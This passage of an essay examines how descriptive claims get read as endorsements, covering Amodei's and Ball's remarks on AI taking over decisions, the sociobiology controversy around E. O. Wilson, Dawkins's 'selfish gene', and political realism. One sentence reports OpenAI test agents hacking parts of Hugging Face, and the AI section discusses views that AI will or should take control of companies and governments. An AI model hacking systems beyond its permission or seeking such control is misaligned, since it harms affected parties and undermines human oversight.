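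| Fully autonomous weapons (February 2026) | They "may at some point be needed" | Conditional recommendation | The need arises only if adversaries have them, and he wants reliability and oversight first. |
| AI leading research (November 2024) | AI systems "will be the leaders" | Prediction | He describes what will happen without judging it. |
| AI distributing resources (2024) | AI systems might decide what to reward people for | Speculation | He offers it as one possible future economy. |

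Axios was right to treat Amodei's remark about safety-critical decisions, which he made to Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*, as a recommendation. It is a strained reading to take "We really want to turn it over" as a forecast of what people will come to want. According to Mills, Amodei added that society would just need time to adapt, which suggests he regards reluctance as a temporary obstacle.

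But that recommendation is much narrower than handing authority to AI. Earlier in the same interview, Amodei said that he did not think AI should replace judges or the Supreme Court, and that someone needs to "hold the button" on swarms of drones, according to the transcript in StationLM's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I* (2026). He hoped that AI could help judges to be fairer and more consistent. Mills herself quotes him as expecting "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", including some in which AI would decide better. This is inconsistent with the bridging premise that AI should make whatever decisions it makes better, which he seems to accept for some decisions and reject for others.

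The remark about weapons comes from CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, conducted hours after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors from doing business with it. Amodei was explaining why Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without any human involvement. He said that adversaries might one day have such weapons and that democracies might then need them too, but immediately added that current AI was nowhere near reliable enough. He also worried about who would be accountable for an army of ten million drones controlled by one person or a small group. He said military officers should make decisions about war themselves and "not turn it over completely to a machine".

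Mills included the condition about adversaries but left out that Amodei was defending a refusal to supply these weapons. Still, Amodei did more than predict that other countries would build them. He said Anthropic was "not categorically against" them and had offered to help the Pentagon develop prototypes. People who oppose autonomous weapons in all circumstances therefore have a real disagreement with him. But he does not think a rival's having a weapon is enough to justify using it. When the interviewer pressed him about adversaries, he said, "We can't just be a total race to the bottom."

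The third remark is a plain prediction. Amodei expected AI systems to become principal investigators, the scientists who run research groups, and to be "ordering humans or other AI systems around". The Straits Times introduced the same words with "he predicted", whereas Mills listed them among the things Amodei thinks best. Mills's reading has some support, because Amodei told Douthat that he went into AI hoping to speed up biology, and that AI should be thought of as doing the biologist's whole job. But a person can want AI to find a cure for cancer without wanting it to give scientists orders, and the sentence Mills quotes does not show whether Amodei wants that too.

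The fourth remark comes from Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). It describes an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", a judgment that could be "derived from human values". Mills fairly described this as one possible future, but it appears in an essay about how AI could go well. Amodei told Douthat that he did not know how likely the essay's vision was, but "we got to lay out a dream". A reader could reasonably conclude that he would find such an economy acceptable, though not that he recommends it.

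His distinction between governing and doing tasks fits some of these remarks better than others. Driving a car is a task, while deciding what every person in an economy receives is close to what most people mean by governing. Running a laboratory and choosing whom to shoot are in between, because each is a job that also gives whoever does it power over people.

Automating enough tasks could also change who governs. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), Dean Ball of OpenAI argues that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate. If AI did their work, ordinary people could lose most of their power even if they still voted. Someone who opposes government by AI, as Amodei does, therefore also needs a view about which tasks people should keep. Amodei offered part of one in his post, writing that "we may want limits" on AI that builds its own successors,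 but he did not say which limits.

### The "silent consensus"

Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, had already named the belief Mills was reporting on the "silent consensus". He used the term in a lecture at Harvard in October and in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay he adapted from the lecture, which was published a week before the Axios story. He said in the lecture that the AI industry has largely accepted that AI will surpass human intelligence and take more and more control of companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people agree on this because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. Ball himself despises the consensus. When Mills asked him about it, he told her the view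 was extremely common in AI safety circles and added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do."

Ball's consensus is about what will happen. Mills's article uses Ball's phrase for the consensus she described at Anthropic, even though that one is also about what should happen.

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an essay from two weeks before the Axios story, quotes two people whose views differ more than they might appear to. One builds AI at a large company and told Teslo that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome". He saw no alternative because he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence, and he considered such rule much better than everyone dying. The other is the blogger Scott Alexander. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the values they intended, Alexander would "rather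 let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Alexander was making a conditional recommendation, while the AI developer was making a prediction and comparing two outcomes he did not want. If a reporter had asked the developer whether humanity should hand over authority, he might still have said yes, and a story could then have counted him and Alexander as supporters of the same idea.

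Reporting "will" and "should" together makes it hard to know how to answer these people. Evidence that governments could stop superintelligence might change the developer's mind completely, but it would not change Alexander's, because he would prefer the handover even if people could avoid it. Persuading him would require arguing that self-government is valuable in itself, or that nobody could ever be sure enough that an AI was aligned. Ball makes a factual argument and a moral one. He says believers in the silent consensus would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has, so they may be wrong about how fast AI will displace people. He also argues that no amount of scientific discovery or economic growth would justify the loss of individual autonomy.

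The combined wording also doesn't show how many people hold each view. Suppose 50 employees expect a handover. Mills's sentence could describe a company where all 50 welcome it or one where only five do. Those companies would have very different cultures, and in the second, the other 45 employees may be allies of anyone trying to prevent the handover.

Ball could easily be misrepresented in the same way. He conceded in a Harvard lecture that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". He was admitting that his hopes might prove wrong, but the remark would look like a proposal to abandon liberalism if it appeared in a list of areas where he thinks humans should step back.

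### What each side stood to gain

Anthropic had gone public the week before, and on the day of Amodei's denial its shares fell below their first-day price. Any chief executive in that position would disown an unpopular opinion, whether or not he held it, so the denial is weak evidence of what Amodei believes. His refusal to supply autonomous weapons is better evidence, because it lost the company business. His distinction between governing and tasks suits Anthropic, which makes its money from people who hand tasks to Claude. In September, Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to the company's filing for the share sale. This commercial interest is a reason to ask exactly where he would draw the line, though it does not make the distinction wrong.

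Anthropic's competitors gain if the public thinks Anthropic wants to put AI in charge. Amodei accused unnamed AI executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", meaning that they repeat slogans about human control while building the same kind of products. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with him about the slogans. The stated positions are close. Castro noted that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". OpenAI had its own reason to emphasize human control, since in July hundreds of its test agents had hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for developing AI.

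Ball works for OpenAI too, where his team shapes frontier AI policy and reports to the chief strategy officer, according to Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*. His essay carries a note that the views are his own. He told Mills that many people who expect AI to take over do not want it to. This is more credible from him than it would be from an Anthropic executive, because a competitor of Anthropic would have gained more by saying that all of them want it.

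All the companies had a political reason to distance themselves from the idea. Mills reported that some AI leaders privately feared that talk of handing over decisions was feeding a public backlash. That same week Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Axios had an exclusive story to promote, and a clash over free will is a more exciting subject than a disagreement about which tasks to automate. Its unnamed sources may also have had motives, but readers cannot judge those without knowing who the sources are.

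## Why was sociobiology read as a defense of the existing order?

Readers of the Axios story had to guess at the private opinions of unnamed people. The biologist Edward O. Wilson, by contrast, published his science and his views on ethics over several decades, so anyone can compare what his critics said he approved of with what he wrote. Wilson, who studied ants at Harvard, published *Sociobiology: The New Synthesis* in 1975. Within months, a group that included two scientists from his own building accused him of using genetics to excuse existing inequalities.

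### What the book claimed about people

Sociobiology is the study of the biological basis of social behavior. Its central puzzle is altruism, since natural selection would seem to eliminate animals that help others at their own expense. The biologist William Hamilton explained much of this in 1964. A gene for helping relatives can spread if rb > c, where c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related (one half for full siblings). Such a gene can therefore spread if giving up one offspring lets a full brother or sister raise more than two extra. Wilson applied this and related ideas to animals from corals to chimpanzees.

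Wilson's (1976) *Academic Vigilantism and the Political Significance of Sociobiology* pointed out that only the last of the book's 27 chapters and some scattered paragraphs concerned humans. In that chapter he proposed to look at people "as though we were zoologists from another planet", a view from which the humanities and social sciences "shrink to specialized branches of biology". Time's *Tactful Approach* called the chapter "almost offhand" and picked out its speculations that the sexual division of labor has a genetic basis, that there may be genes for homosexuality and spite, and that genetic traits may be loosely correlated with worldly success. Homosexuality was a puzzle because it seemed to reduce the number of children a person had. Wilson suggested that homosexual members of early societies might have helped their relatives raise more children, in which case selection could favor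 the trait under Hamilton's inequality.

Wilson also argued, in the first chapter, that philosophers who consult their intuitions about good and evil are consulting emotions that natural selection built into the brain. In the last chapter, he suggested that the time might have come to take ethics out of philosophers' hands for a while and have it "biologicized". This could mean explaining why people have the moral feelings they do, which is descriptive, or using biology to decide which of those feelings to follow, which is normative. Wilson did not clearly choose between the two, and *E. O. Wilson as Moralist*, by the theologian Pope, finds both kinds of analysis in his work.

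### "What exists is good"

Allen, Beckwith and colleagues (1975) attacked Wilson's work in *Against “Sociobiology”*, published in *The New York Review of Books* on November 13, 1975. They were sixteen people from the Boston area, among them the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould, the geneticist Richard Lewontin, several students and a schoolteacher. They belonged to what became known as the Sociobiology Study Group of Science for the People, a left-wing organization. They placed Wilson in a line of "biological determinists" that began with Herbert Spencer, who coined "survival of the fittest". They wrote that such theories keep returning, despite strong scientific objections, because they justify the privileges of some classes, races and one sex. They added that earlier versions had been a basis for American sterilization laws and for the policies that led to the Nazi gas chambers.

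The signers summed up Wilson's reasoning as "what exists is adaptive, what is adaptive is good, therefore what exists is good." The argument is valid, and its second step is a bridging premise. But none of the passages they quoted from the book states that premise, and Wilson had written something close to the opposite. An obituary reposted online as *E O Wilson has passed on* quotes his remark that "it is possible to be unhappy and very adaptive".

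Wilson did not hold the first premise either. The signers complained that he explained social unrest and xenophobia as maladaptive remnants of hunter-gatherer life, and they quoted him calling people's responses to other groups "still crude and primitive". He would not have called them that if he thought whatever exists is good. The signers saw these passages as evidence that Wilson sorted behavior into adaptive and maladaptive according to his own preferences. That complaint is fairer, but it is about bias in how he chose his explanations, not about approval of everything he explained.

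Wilson replied in The New York Review of Books on December 11 that on the most crucial points he had said the opposite of what the signers claimed. For instance, they had written that he made human slavery seem natural by describing "slavery" among ants. Wilson quoted his own article from that June, in which he wrote that ant slavery probably held no lesson for people and that human slavery strongly conflicts with most societies' morals. The signers plainly misrepresented him when they quoted him as answering "the very opposite could be true" to the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's view that culture had taken over from genes in human evolution. In the book, Wilson wrote that sentence fourteen lines later to make a smaller point, that a trait missing from a few societies may still have a genetic basis.

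His best evidence was an essay he had published in *The New York Times Magazine* on October 12, a month before the letter. In it he warned of "a dangerous trap in sociobiology", the naturalistic fallacy, "which uncritically concludes that what is, should be". He wrote that a genetic tendency cannot justify continuing a practice. Readiness for war may have helped our Neolithic ancestors but could now lead to "global suicide", he argued, and large families, once a source of security, now led to environmental disaster. He insisted that human nature could adapt to "more encompassing forms of altruism and social justice".

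The disclaimer is clear, but in it Wilson rejects only the first premise of the argument the signers attributed to him, that what exists is still adaptive. His stated reason for not following old instincts in a new environment is that doing so "would be bad biology". He did not say whether something that really was adaptive today would be good for that reason. The disclaimer also appeared in a magazine and not in the book, where he had felt less free to discuss his opinions. The signers may have finished their letter before it appeared. They had less excuse the following March, when an enlarged group of 35 published a longer critique and still did not mention it.

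Most early readers did not share the group's interpretation. Wilson wrote that none of the many other scientists whose reviews he had seen found a reactionary message in the book. His opponents Beckwith and Lange (1978) similarly recalled, in *AAAS: Sociobiology on the Run*, that the first reaction was "universally positive" until the Study Group's letter.

### Wilson's own steps from "is" to "ought"

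Wilson nevertheless drew political and moral conclusions from biology. In the 1976 article in which he denied having a political message, he argued that people's inherited emotions evolved under conditions that have mostly disappeared, so we will have to "pick and choose" among them. He thought this should make people cautious about radical social change "based on utopian intuition". To get from the biology to this advice, he needed only the modest assumption that we should be careful about rebuilding a society when we don't know how its members will react. But it is still political advice against the kind of change his critics wanted.

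Wilson went further and wrote that, if his interpretation was correct, people have innate rights "rooted in the ineradicable drives for survival and self-esteem". This is the step that Hume wanted writers to explain. A drive for self-esteem does not give anyone a right to it unless people have a right to whatever they are strongly driven to seek. Wilson would not have accepted that, because he thought people might also have inherited a drive to make war on their neighbors.

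Three years later, Wilson said in *Comparative Social Theory* (1979), a lecture at the University of Michigan, that "the naturalistic fallacy is much less a fallacy than previously supposed". He repeated that innate moral feelings are not automatically good, and granted that people could in principle base their morals on something unrelated to genetic fitness, but he doubted that they ever would. He argued that our innate precepts "constitute our ultimate guides", and that ignoring them for long would lead to dissatisfaction, social instability and "massive losses in genetic fitness". Almost everyone would count the first two as harms, but the third is a harm in itself only if genetic fitness is good. So by 1979 Wilson was close to the premise that the Study Group had attributed to him in 1975.

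Wilson's examples in the lecture did not defend the existing order, though. He thought homosexuality might be "as fully 'natural' as heterosexual behavior", so nobody could justify suppressing homosexuals for violating natural law. Many American states still outlawed gay sex at the time. This argument needs no bridging premise, because Wilson was only disputing a factual claim on which other people had based their condemnation. He called incest evil mainly because it causes developmental abnormalities in children, a reason most people would accept without any theory of evolution. His statement that family loyalties would continue to "erode egalitarian communal experiments" was a prediction, though one that would disappoint people living in communes.

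*Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), which Wilson wrote with the philosopher Michael Ruse, continued the argument by rejecting the idea of an absolute barrier between "is" and "ought". Yet in a 2009 interview that Dreger (2021) published as *A Conversation with E.O. Wilson (1929–2021)*, he said, "I have not committed the naturalist fallacy and never even thought of it." He compared studying human nature to studying disease, since nobody who finds the cause of an illness concludes that people ought to be ill. The comparison fits his remarks on war and xenophobia well, but not his remarks on rights or "ultimate guides", where he treated human nature as a source of guidance on how to live.

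So the Study Group misidentified Wilson's argument and was wrong about most of what he approved of, but it was right that he did not keep his biology and his ethics separate. His warnings about the fallacy gave little reason to expect what he said in the Michigan lecture.

### Bad science, or science with bad uses?

The group's longer critique, *Sociobiology: Another Biological Determinism* (Sociobiology Study Group, 1976), argues that Wilson's claims about humans were poorly supported and that people would use them to defend injustice. These two objections are easy to confuse.

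The group's first scientific objection was that there was no evidence for a genetic basis of human social institutions. Wilson had written of "conformer genes" and similar things without showing that they existed. He replied that he had never meant one gene for each behavior, and that no upbringing could make people live like baboons or gibbons, so human social behavior must be under some genetic control. That is true, but it doesn't show that people evolved to be territorial or to indoctrinate one another.

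The group also argued that the theory could explain anything. If people are selfish, selection favored selfish individuals; if they help relatives, that is kin selection; if they help strangers, they expect something in return. "Nothing is explained because everything is explained", they wrote. A real test of the kin selection explanation for homosexuality, for example, would require estimates of how many extra children the relatives raised and how many the helper gave up. Wilson instead offered a story in which the gain would be large enough to offset the loss. He answered that he had proposed competing hypotheses, and that he had presented prehistoric warfare as "a working hypothesis, not as a fact".

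People who had no quarrel with Wilson's politics raised some of the same objections. Allan Mazur, a sociologist who was glad to see biology taken seriously in his field, thought the chapter on humans was poor and that most of Wilson's theorizing could not be falsified. Beckwith and Lange quote George Barlow, who considered himself a sociobiologist, as writing that most biologists thought Wilson "took all too much license" in the last chapter. But later research has also weakened the Study Group's own position. In its 1975 letter, the group suspected that human biological universals lay mostly in "eating, excreting and sleeping". Studies of twins and adopted children have since found that differences between people in most psychological traits are partly heritable. These findings do not confirm Wilson's evolutionary explanations, because a trait can be heritable without being an adaptation.

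The political objection did not depend on what Wilson wanted. The Study Group wrote in 1976 that the issue was "not the motivation of individual creators of determinist theories" but how such theories help to legitimate aggression, male dominance and inequality. It noted that some determinists "dissociate themselves" from the consequences. This charge differs from the one in the letter. A disclaimer can answer the charge that a theorist approves of these things, but it does little to answer the charge that other people will use the theory to justify them.

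The group's evidence that sociobiology would be used to defend the existing order was mostly historical. Spencer had argued in 1851 that poverty and starvation cleansed society of the unfit, and in 1940 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz had used theories of animal behavior to call for exterminating people he considered inferior. The group had less evidence about sociobiology itself. Egelman, Beckwith and Alper wrote in *Sociobiology*, a letter to *The Harvard Crimson*, that people in Europe were vigorously using its ideas to justify "reactionary social measures". Members of the group also showed a film for high schools, *Sociobiology: Doing What Comes Naturally*, as an example of how the ideas supported the status quo. The title alone makes their concern understandable. Possible misuse is a reason to write carefully or to demand strong evidence, but it doesn't affect whether a claim is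 true.

Wilson called his opponents' mistake the "Fallacy of the Political Consequent", the assumption that each scientific theory leads to one kind of politics. His counterexample was the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who believed as firmly as the Study Group that the environment shapes behavior, but drew political conclusions that the radical left hated. He also quoted the linguist Noam Chomsky, who was well to the left and asked why, if people have no fixed nature, those who claim special knowledge should not control them.

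Wilson then went too far by arguing from political consequences himself. If culture creates all values, he argued, then the culture of the powerful will decide which values count, and this "must inevitably validate the status quo". He concluded that his critics' belief in complete environmental control "is wrong". Read literally, that is the moralistic fallacy, which treats a claim as false because its consequences would be bad. He went on to say that the evidence for genetic influence was decisive, and he should have relied on that evidence.

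### The pitcher of water

The accusation became cruder as it spread. According to Wilson, one professor in the Study Group told a student newspaper in December 1975 that sociobiology "is not a racist doctrine", but that any form of genetic determinism encourages other forms, including belief in superior races. At about the same time, students in the Harvard-Radcliffe Committee Against Racism cited the Study Group as their authority for leaflets calling the book "dangerously racist".

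In February 1978 Wilson was due to speak in Washington at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Beckwith and Lange, who attended for the Study Group, reported that 10 to 15 members of the Committee Against Racism marched onto the stage, shouted "Racist Wilson you can't hide, we charge you with genocide", and poured water over his head. Wilson, whose broken ankle was in a cast, dried himself and gave his talk.

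Gould had just criticized sociobiology from the same platform. Wilson recalled to Dreger that Gould told the protesters he understood their motives but that violence was the wrong way to act on them. Another member of the Study Group also dissociated the group from the attack. Much of the audience gave Wilson a standing ovation, and Beckwith and Lange complained that the atmosphere made it hard to challenge his talk and that the press wrote mainly about the water. The group's scientific objections had been gaining ground among other speakers, but they got less attention than a slogan the group had not written.

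### Segerstråle on what drove both sides

The sociologist Ullica Segerstråle followed the controversy for more than twenty years and interviewed many of the participants. In *Defenders of the Truth* (2000), she argues that each side had both moral and scientific motives. Wilson had grown up a Southern Baptist and lost his faith, and he hoped that evolutionary biology could provide a new foundation for ethics. Lewontin and his allies believed that weak science about human beings was morally wrong because it could hurt people. She calls scientists like Wilson planters, who put out bold ideas and let others sort them later, and scientists like Lewontin weeders, who want to pull up bad ideas before they spread.

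Segerstråle also thinks the critics looked for the worst political use anyone could make of a passage and then treated it as what the author meant. This explains well why the 1975 letter invoked gas chambers and invented a syllogism. A disclaimer does not reassure people who read this way, because they expect an ideologue to include one.

Her account fits some of what the participants said about each other. Wilson told Dreger that Lewontin had twice assured him the attacks came from Lewontin's own ideological beliefs and were not personal or due to professional jealousy. Wilson also thought his critics "believed what they said", though he suspected Gould of seeking fame.

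The weakness of Segerstråle's even-handed approach is that knowing both sides' motives does not settle which side was right about the book. The critics' objections to Wilson's evidence have to be judged separately from what led them to look for flaws. She was also writing before historians could read some of Wilson's letters. Science for the People's *The Last Refuge of Scoundrels* reports that his archive contains four folders on J. Philippe Rushton, a Canadian psychologist who claimed that races differ genetically in intelligence and behavior. When Rushton's department was defending sanctions against him for scholarly misconduct, Wilson wrote a strong letter in his support. Wilson said almost nothing about race in the 1975 book, and a letter written years later does not change that. But the letter makes it harder to accept without question his statement to Dreger that racism "never even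 entered my thinking," and it gives people who distrusted his assurances a stronger case than Segerstråle allowed them.

### Dawkins, Midgley and the word "selfish"

Unlike Wilson, Richard Dawkins put his disclaimer in the first chapter of his book, *The Selfish Gene* (1976). "I am not advocating a morality based on evolution", he wrote. He expected trouble from people who cannot tell a statement of what is the case from advocacy of what ought to be. He added that a society based on the gene's law of ruthless selfishness would be very nasty to live in.

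He also defined "selfish" by effects rather than motives, as Hendrycks later did for AI systems. Genes have no motives, and he called them "selfish" because the ones that exist today are those whose effects got them copied. By Hamilton's inequality, those effects can include making an animal sacrifice itself for its family.

But Dawkins did not keep to the definition. On the same page as one of his disclaimers, he urged readers to "try to teach generosity and altruism, because we are born selfish". Babies, unlike genes, can be selfish in the ordinary sense, but the theory does not imply that they are. Since Dawkins was recommending generosity, no careful reader could think he approved of selfishness, but even a careful reader could easily think he had proved that people are selfish by nature.

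The philosopher Mary Midgley read Dawkins in roughly that way. Her article "Gene-Juggling" (1979), in the journal *Philosophy*, opens with the remark that genes cannot be selfish or unselfish any more than atoms can be jealous. She took his central point to be that human emotions are exclusively self-interested, and objected that he had reached this conclusion by treating genes as if they had emotions. Dawkins replied in the same journal with "In Defence of Selfish Genes" (1981). He protested at her hostility and pointed out that he had defined selfishness by its effects, as biologists commonly do, and had explicitly set feelings aside. In 1983 Midgley apologized for her impatient tone but kept her objections, and argued that talk of selfish genes encourages social Darwinism.

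Dawkins was right about his definition of "selfish", and Midgley misstated his central point, but she was right that readers would not keep to that definition. In his introduction to the thirtieth-anniversary edition in 2006, Dawkins conceded that "born selfish" was misleading and asked readers to mentally delete the sentence containing it. He also wrote that he was mortified to read in *The Guardian* that *The Selfish Gene* was the favorite book of Jeff Skilling, the former chief executive of the bankrupt energy company Enron, and that Skilling had drawn social Darwinist inspiration from it. By this account, Skilling read the book as an endorsement of ruthlessness, as hostile critics did, but he welcomed it.

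Dawkins said plainly in his first chapter that he was not recommending selfishness, and anyone who accused him of it had to ignore that statement. The disclaimer had some effect, since Midgley's main complaint in 1979 was about what he thought people are like, more than about what he thought they should do. But it only addressed the inference from "is" to "ought". The inference from selfish genes to selfish people goes from one factual claim to another, so explaining Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought" would not have prevented it.

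### An explanation offered as prevention

The biologist Randy Thornhill and the anthropologist Craig Palmer wrote in *A Natural History of Rape* (2000) that they wanted to see rape eradicated, and that it would be easier to prevent if people understood its evolutionary causes. They explained the naturalistic fallacy at length and accused their opponents of committing it.

Thornhill and Palmer disagreed about the cause of rape. Thornhill had studied scorpionflies in which males have a clamp that helps them force females to mate. He thought that rape in humans might also be an adaptation, favored because it sometimes produced offspring. Palmer thought it was a by-product of other adaptations, such as men's desire for many partners. Both rejected the view, common among feminists and social scientists, that rapists are motivated by power, not sex.

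Some people thought Thornhill and Palmer were excusing rapists, because men cannot be blamed for doing what they evolved to do. This was a misreading, since Thornhill and Palmer supported punishment and said that explaining a crime does not excuse it. Other critics understood the argument but disputed the evidence. The biologists Jerry Coyne and Andrew Berry argued in *Nature* that if rape were an adaptation for reproduction, rapists should mostly choose women who can become pregnant, but in a 1992 survey 29 percent of American victims had been under eleven, an age group that made up only about 15 percent of the female population.

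This scientific dispute was more urgent because Thornhill and Palmer wanted governments to use their theory to prevent rape. They proposed a course that would teach young men about their evolved impulses, perhaps before they could get a driver's license, and they wanted young women to be told how dress and behavior might affect their risk. If the theory was wrong, the advice could waste money or mislead people about where the danger lies. Many critics also objected that the advice to women made them responsible for crimes committed against them. Thornhill and Palmer could not answer that objection by pointing out that "is" does not imply "ought", because it was about a policy they had recommended.

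### What a better disclaimer might have done

Wilson came to think he had handled his last chapter badly. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he said he would now make it longer and more cautious, with "a lot about the political dangers on both sides" and concessions to the left about how people on the right might misuse biology. He thought a strong controversy would still have followed, but that these changes would have "disarmed" his Harvard colleagues.

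He was probably right about one part of the attack. If the book had included the October warning, the signers could hardly have attributed "what is adaptive is good" to him without mentioning it. What happened to Dawkins and to Thornhill and Palmer suggests that the other criticisms would have been made anyway. A warning about the naturalistic fallacy would not have provided the missing evidence for conformer genes, and the Study Group had said in print that it did not care whether authors dissociated themselves from the consequences. These opponents were also unusually committed and well read, so their reactions are a poor guide to how ordinary readers respond to evolutionary explanations. Psychologists have since tested those responses in experiments.

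Wilson's warning was also incomplete, because he told readers which inference he rejected but not which ones he accepted. He thought that inherited feelings should guide morality to some extent, that people have rights because of their drives, and that utopian reforms deserve suspicion. If he had stated and defended those premises in 1975, the Study Group could have argued with his actual values instead of inventing some for him.

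## Why are realists accused of approving of power politics?

Political realists have faced a similar accusation for much longer than sociobiologists have. Realists study relations between states, and they start from the fact that there is no world government. A shopkeeper can call the police about a robber, but a country facing an invasion can't call anyone who is obliged to come. Realists call this lack of a common authority anarchy, and they don't mean constant disorder by it. They conclude that each state must rely on its own power. Hendrycks and his co-authors used the same reasoning when they proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

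The word "must" is ambiguous here. A realist might mean that states which neglect their power tend to lose wars, that governments would be wise to build up their power, or that nobody can blame a government for attacking a neighbor to gain more of it. Only the last claim excuses aggression, but critics of realism have often taken realists to mean it.

Readers have had the same trouble with Thucydides, the ancient Greek historian whom realists count as a founder. He reports that in 416 BC Athenian envoys told the people of Melos, a small island, to forget about justice, because the strong get as much as they can and the weak must accept it. The Melians refused to surrender, and the Athenians killed the men and enslaved everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* warns against quoting the envoys as if Thucydides agreed with them, since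 he also gives the Melians' replies and goes on to describe how Athens overestimated its strength, attacked Sicily and lost the war.

### Carr and Morgenthau

E. H. Carr, a former British diplomat, made the best-known early case for realism in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). He attacked the "utopians" who expected the League of Nations, international law and public opinion to prevent another world war. They believed all countries have the same interest in peace. Carr replied that peace mostly suits countries that already have what they want, and that these countries mistake their own interests for universal morality.

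Some of the people Carr attacked concluded that he had no morality to offer. The peace campaigner Norman Angell called his book "sophisticated moral nihilism" and said it gave "aid and comfort" to the followers of both Marx and Hitler, according to Peter Wilson's *The myth of the 'First Great Debate'* (1998). The economist Friedrich Hayek counted Carr among the "totalitarians in our midst".

Carr's chapter *The Limitations of Realism* (1939, republished 2016) argues that consistent realism leaves out four things political thinking needs: a finite goal, an emotional appeal, a right of moral judgment and "a ground for action". Someone who knows only that states struggle for power has no reason to prefer one outcome to another, which is Hume's point that an "ought" doesn't follow from an "is", applied to foreign policy. Carr also distrusted claims of inevitability because he thought that people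 who call a trend irresistible often don't want to resist it.

Carr wanted change, too. Peter Wilson points out that Carr proposed international public works as a psychological substitute for war, and later a European Planning Authority. Wilson adds that most of Carr's critics overlooked these ideas.

The critics had a better case against one of Carr's recommendations. He held that countries that benefit from the international order can keep it only by making concessions to those that don't. In 1939 the most important dissatisfied country was Nazi Germany. In the book's first edition, Carr described the Munich agreement, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, as the nearest thing in recent years to settling a major dispute by peaceful change. He cut the passage from the 1946 edition. Richard Crossman, later a Labour minister, admired Carr's attack on the utopians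 but objected in November 1939 that he treated Hitler as a "modern Bismarck", a statesman with limited aims. Carr's advice depended on a misjudgment of what the Nazis wanted, which he could have made without liking them.

Carr's choice of words made him easier to misread. The philosopher Susan Stebbing complained that he paired morality with "utopia" and power with "reality" throughout his book, so that morality sounded unreal by definition. The word "realism" has a similar effect, because it is both the name of a theory and a compliment to the people who hold it. Schwarz (2015), in *E.H. Carr and the Realities of World Politics*, considers Carr at least as responsible as his critics for the persistent misreading of his book.

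Hans Morgenthau, a refugee from Nazi Germany, found Carr's morality inadequate although he was a realist himself. He argued that an observer with no moral standard above power will end up assuming that the most powerful are right. A man who was nothing but "political man" would be a beast, he wrote, and one who was nothing but "moral man" would be a fool. In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), he treated prudence, or weighing the likely consequences of an action, as a moral duty for statesmen.

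Morgenthau also wrote that statesmen "think and act in terms of interest defined as power", which reads as a description. But he called a rational foreign policy a good one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this turned the pursuit of power into a norm. He did use his theory as a standard when he criticized the Vietnam War. He argued that the United States had no interest in Vietnam that justified the war, and that sending an army was a poor answer to a mainly political problem. In 1965 he debated President Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, on national television, and the administration dropped him as a consultant. His criticism assumed that statesmen do not always act on their country's real interests. He approved of power politics when it was prudent, and he thought that much of what governments did was imprudent.

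### Waltz's theory and Waltz's advice

Kenneth Waltz wanted a theory that contained no advice. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he compared states to firms in a market. An economist can explain why wasteful firms go bankrupt without being glad that they do, and Waltz wanted to explain in the same way why states keep forming alliances and building up arms, and why they sometimes fight. He said his theory should explain why events recur, "including events that none or few of the actors may like".

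Two years later Waltz published a paper about the spread of nuclear weapons, subtitled "More May Be Better". He argued that nuclear weapons strongly deter attacks because anyone can see what the attacker would suffer. He thought this was as true for small dictatorships as for superpowers, since even a brutal ruler wants a country left to rule. He expected fewer wars if more states gradually acquired nuclear weapons. In 2012 he applied the argument to Iran in an article titled "Why Iran Should Get the Bomb".

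Waltz recommended nuclear weapons because he thought they prevented war, and he called nuclear war a catastrophe, though his phrase "More May Be Better" could suggest that he was fond of them. Craig (2025), in *The normative problem of nuclear war*, reads his later work as openly moral advice. The serious objection to this advice is factual. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz for years, argued that more nuclear states would mean more chances for an accident. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each state has a 0.1 percent chance per year of setting off a weapon by mistake, independently of the others. With n such states, the chance of at least one mistake in a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 0.9 percent for nine states and 3 percent for thirty. Waltz's advice is good only if the spread of weapons prevents enough deliberate wars to outweigh the added risk of accidents.

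In 2004 Waltz answered complaints that his theory ignored morality by saying that adding moral considerations to it would be like adding a warning not to fall off tall buildings to the theory of gravity. Craig finds this ironic, because Waltz had been issuing such warnings for more than twenty years. There is nothing wrong with a theorist doing both, as long as the audience can tell the explanation from the warning.

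Craig's deeper objection is that Waltz's advice about avoiding nuclear war conflicts with his early work, which implied that as long as there is no world government, great powers will sooner or later go to war whatever anyone wants. One reviewer said the work left readers feeling that World War III was inevitable. If war were inevitable, such advice could at most delay it. Waltz gave the advice anyway, so he must have believed that people's decisions could make a difference.

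### "Also a prescriptive theory"

John Mearsheimer called Waltz's theory normative, arguing that Waltz had described how sensible states ought to behave and then dismissed Napoleon, Hitler and other aggressors as exceptions. In Mearsheimer's own theory, offensive realism, aggression is often rational because states can attack one another, cannot be sure of one another's intentions, and have nobody to rescue them. A state is therefore safest when it is by far the strongest in its region, and great powers will try to become that strong when the likely losses are acceptable.

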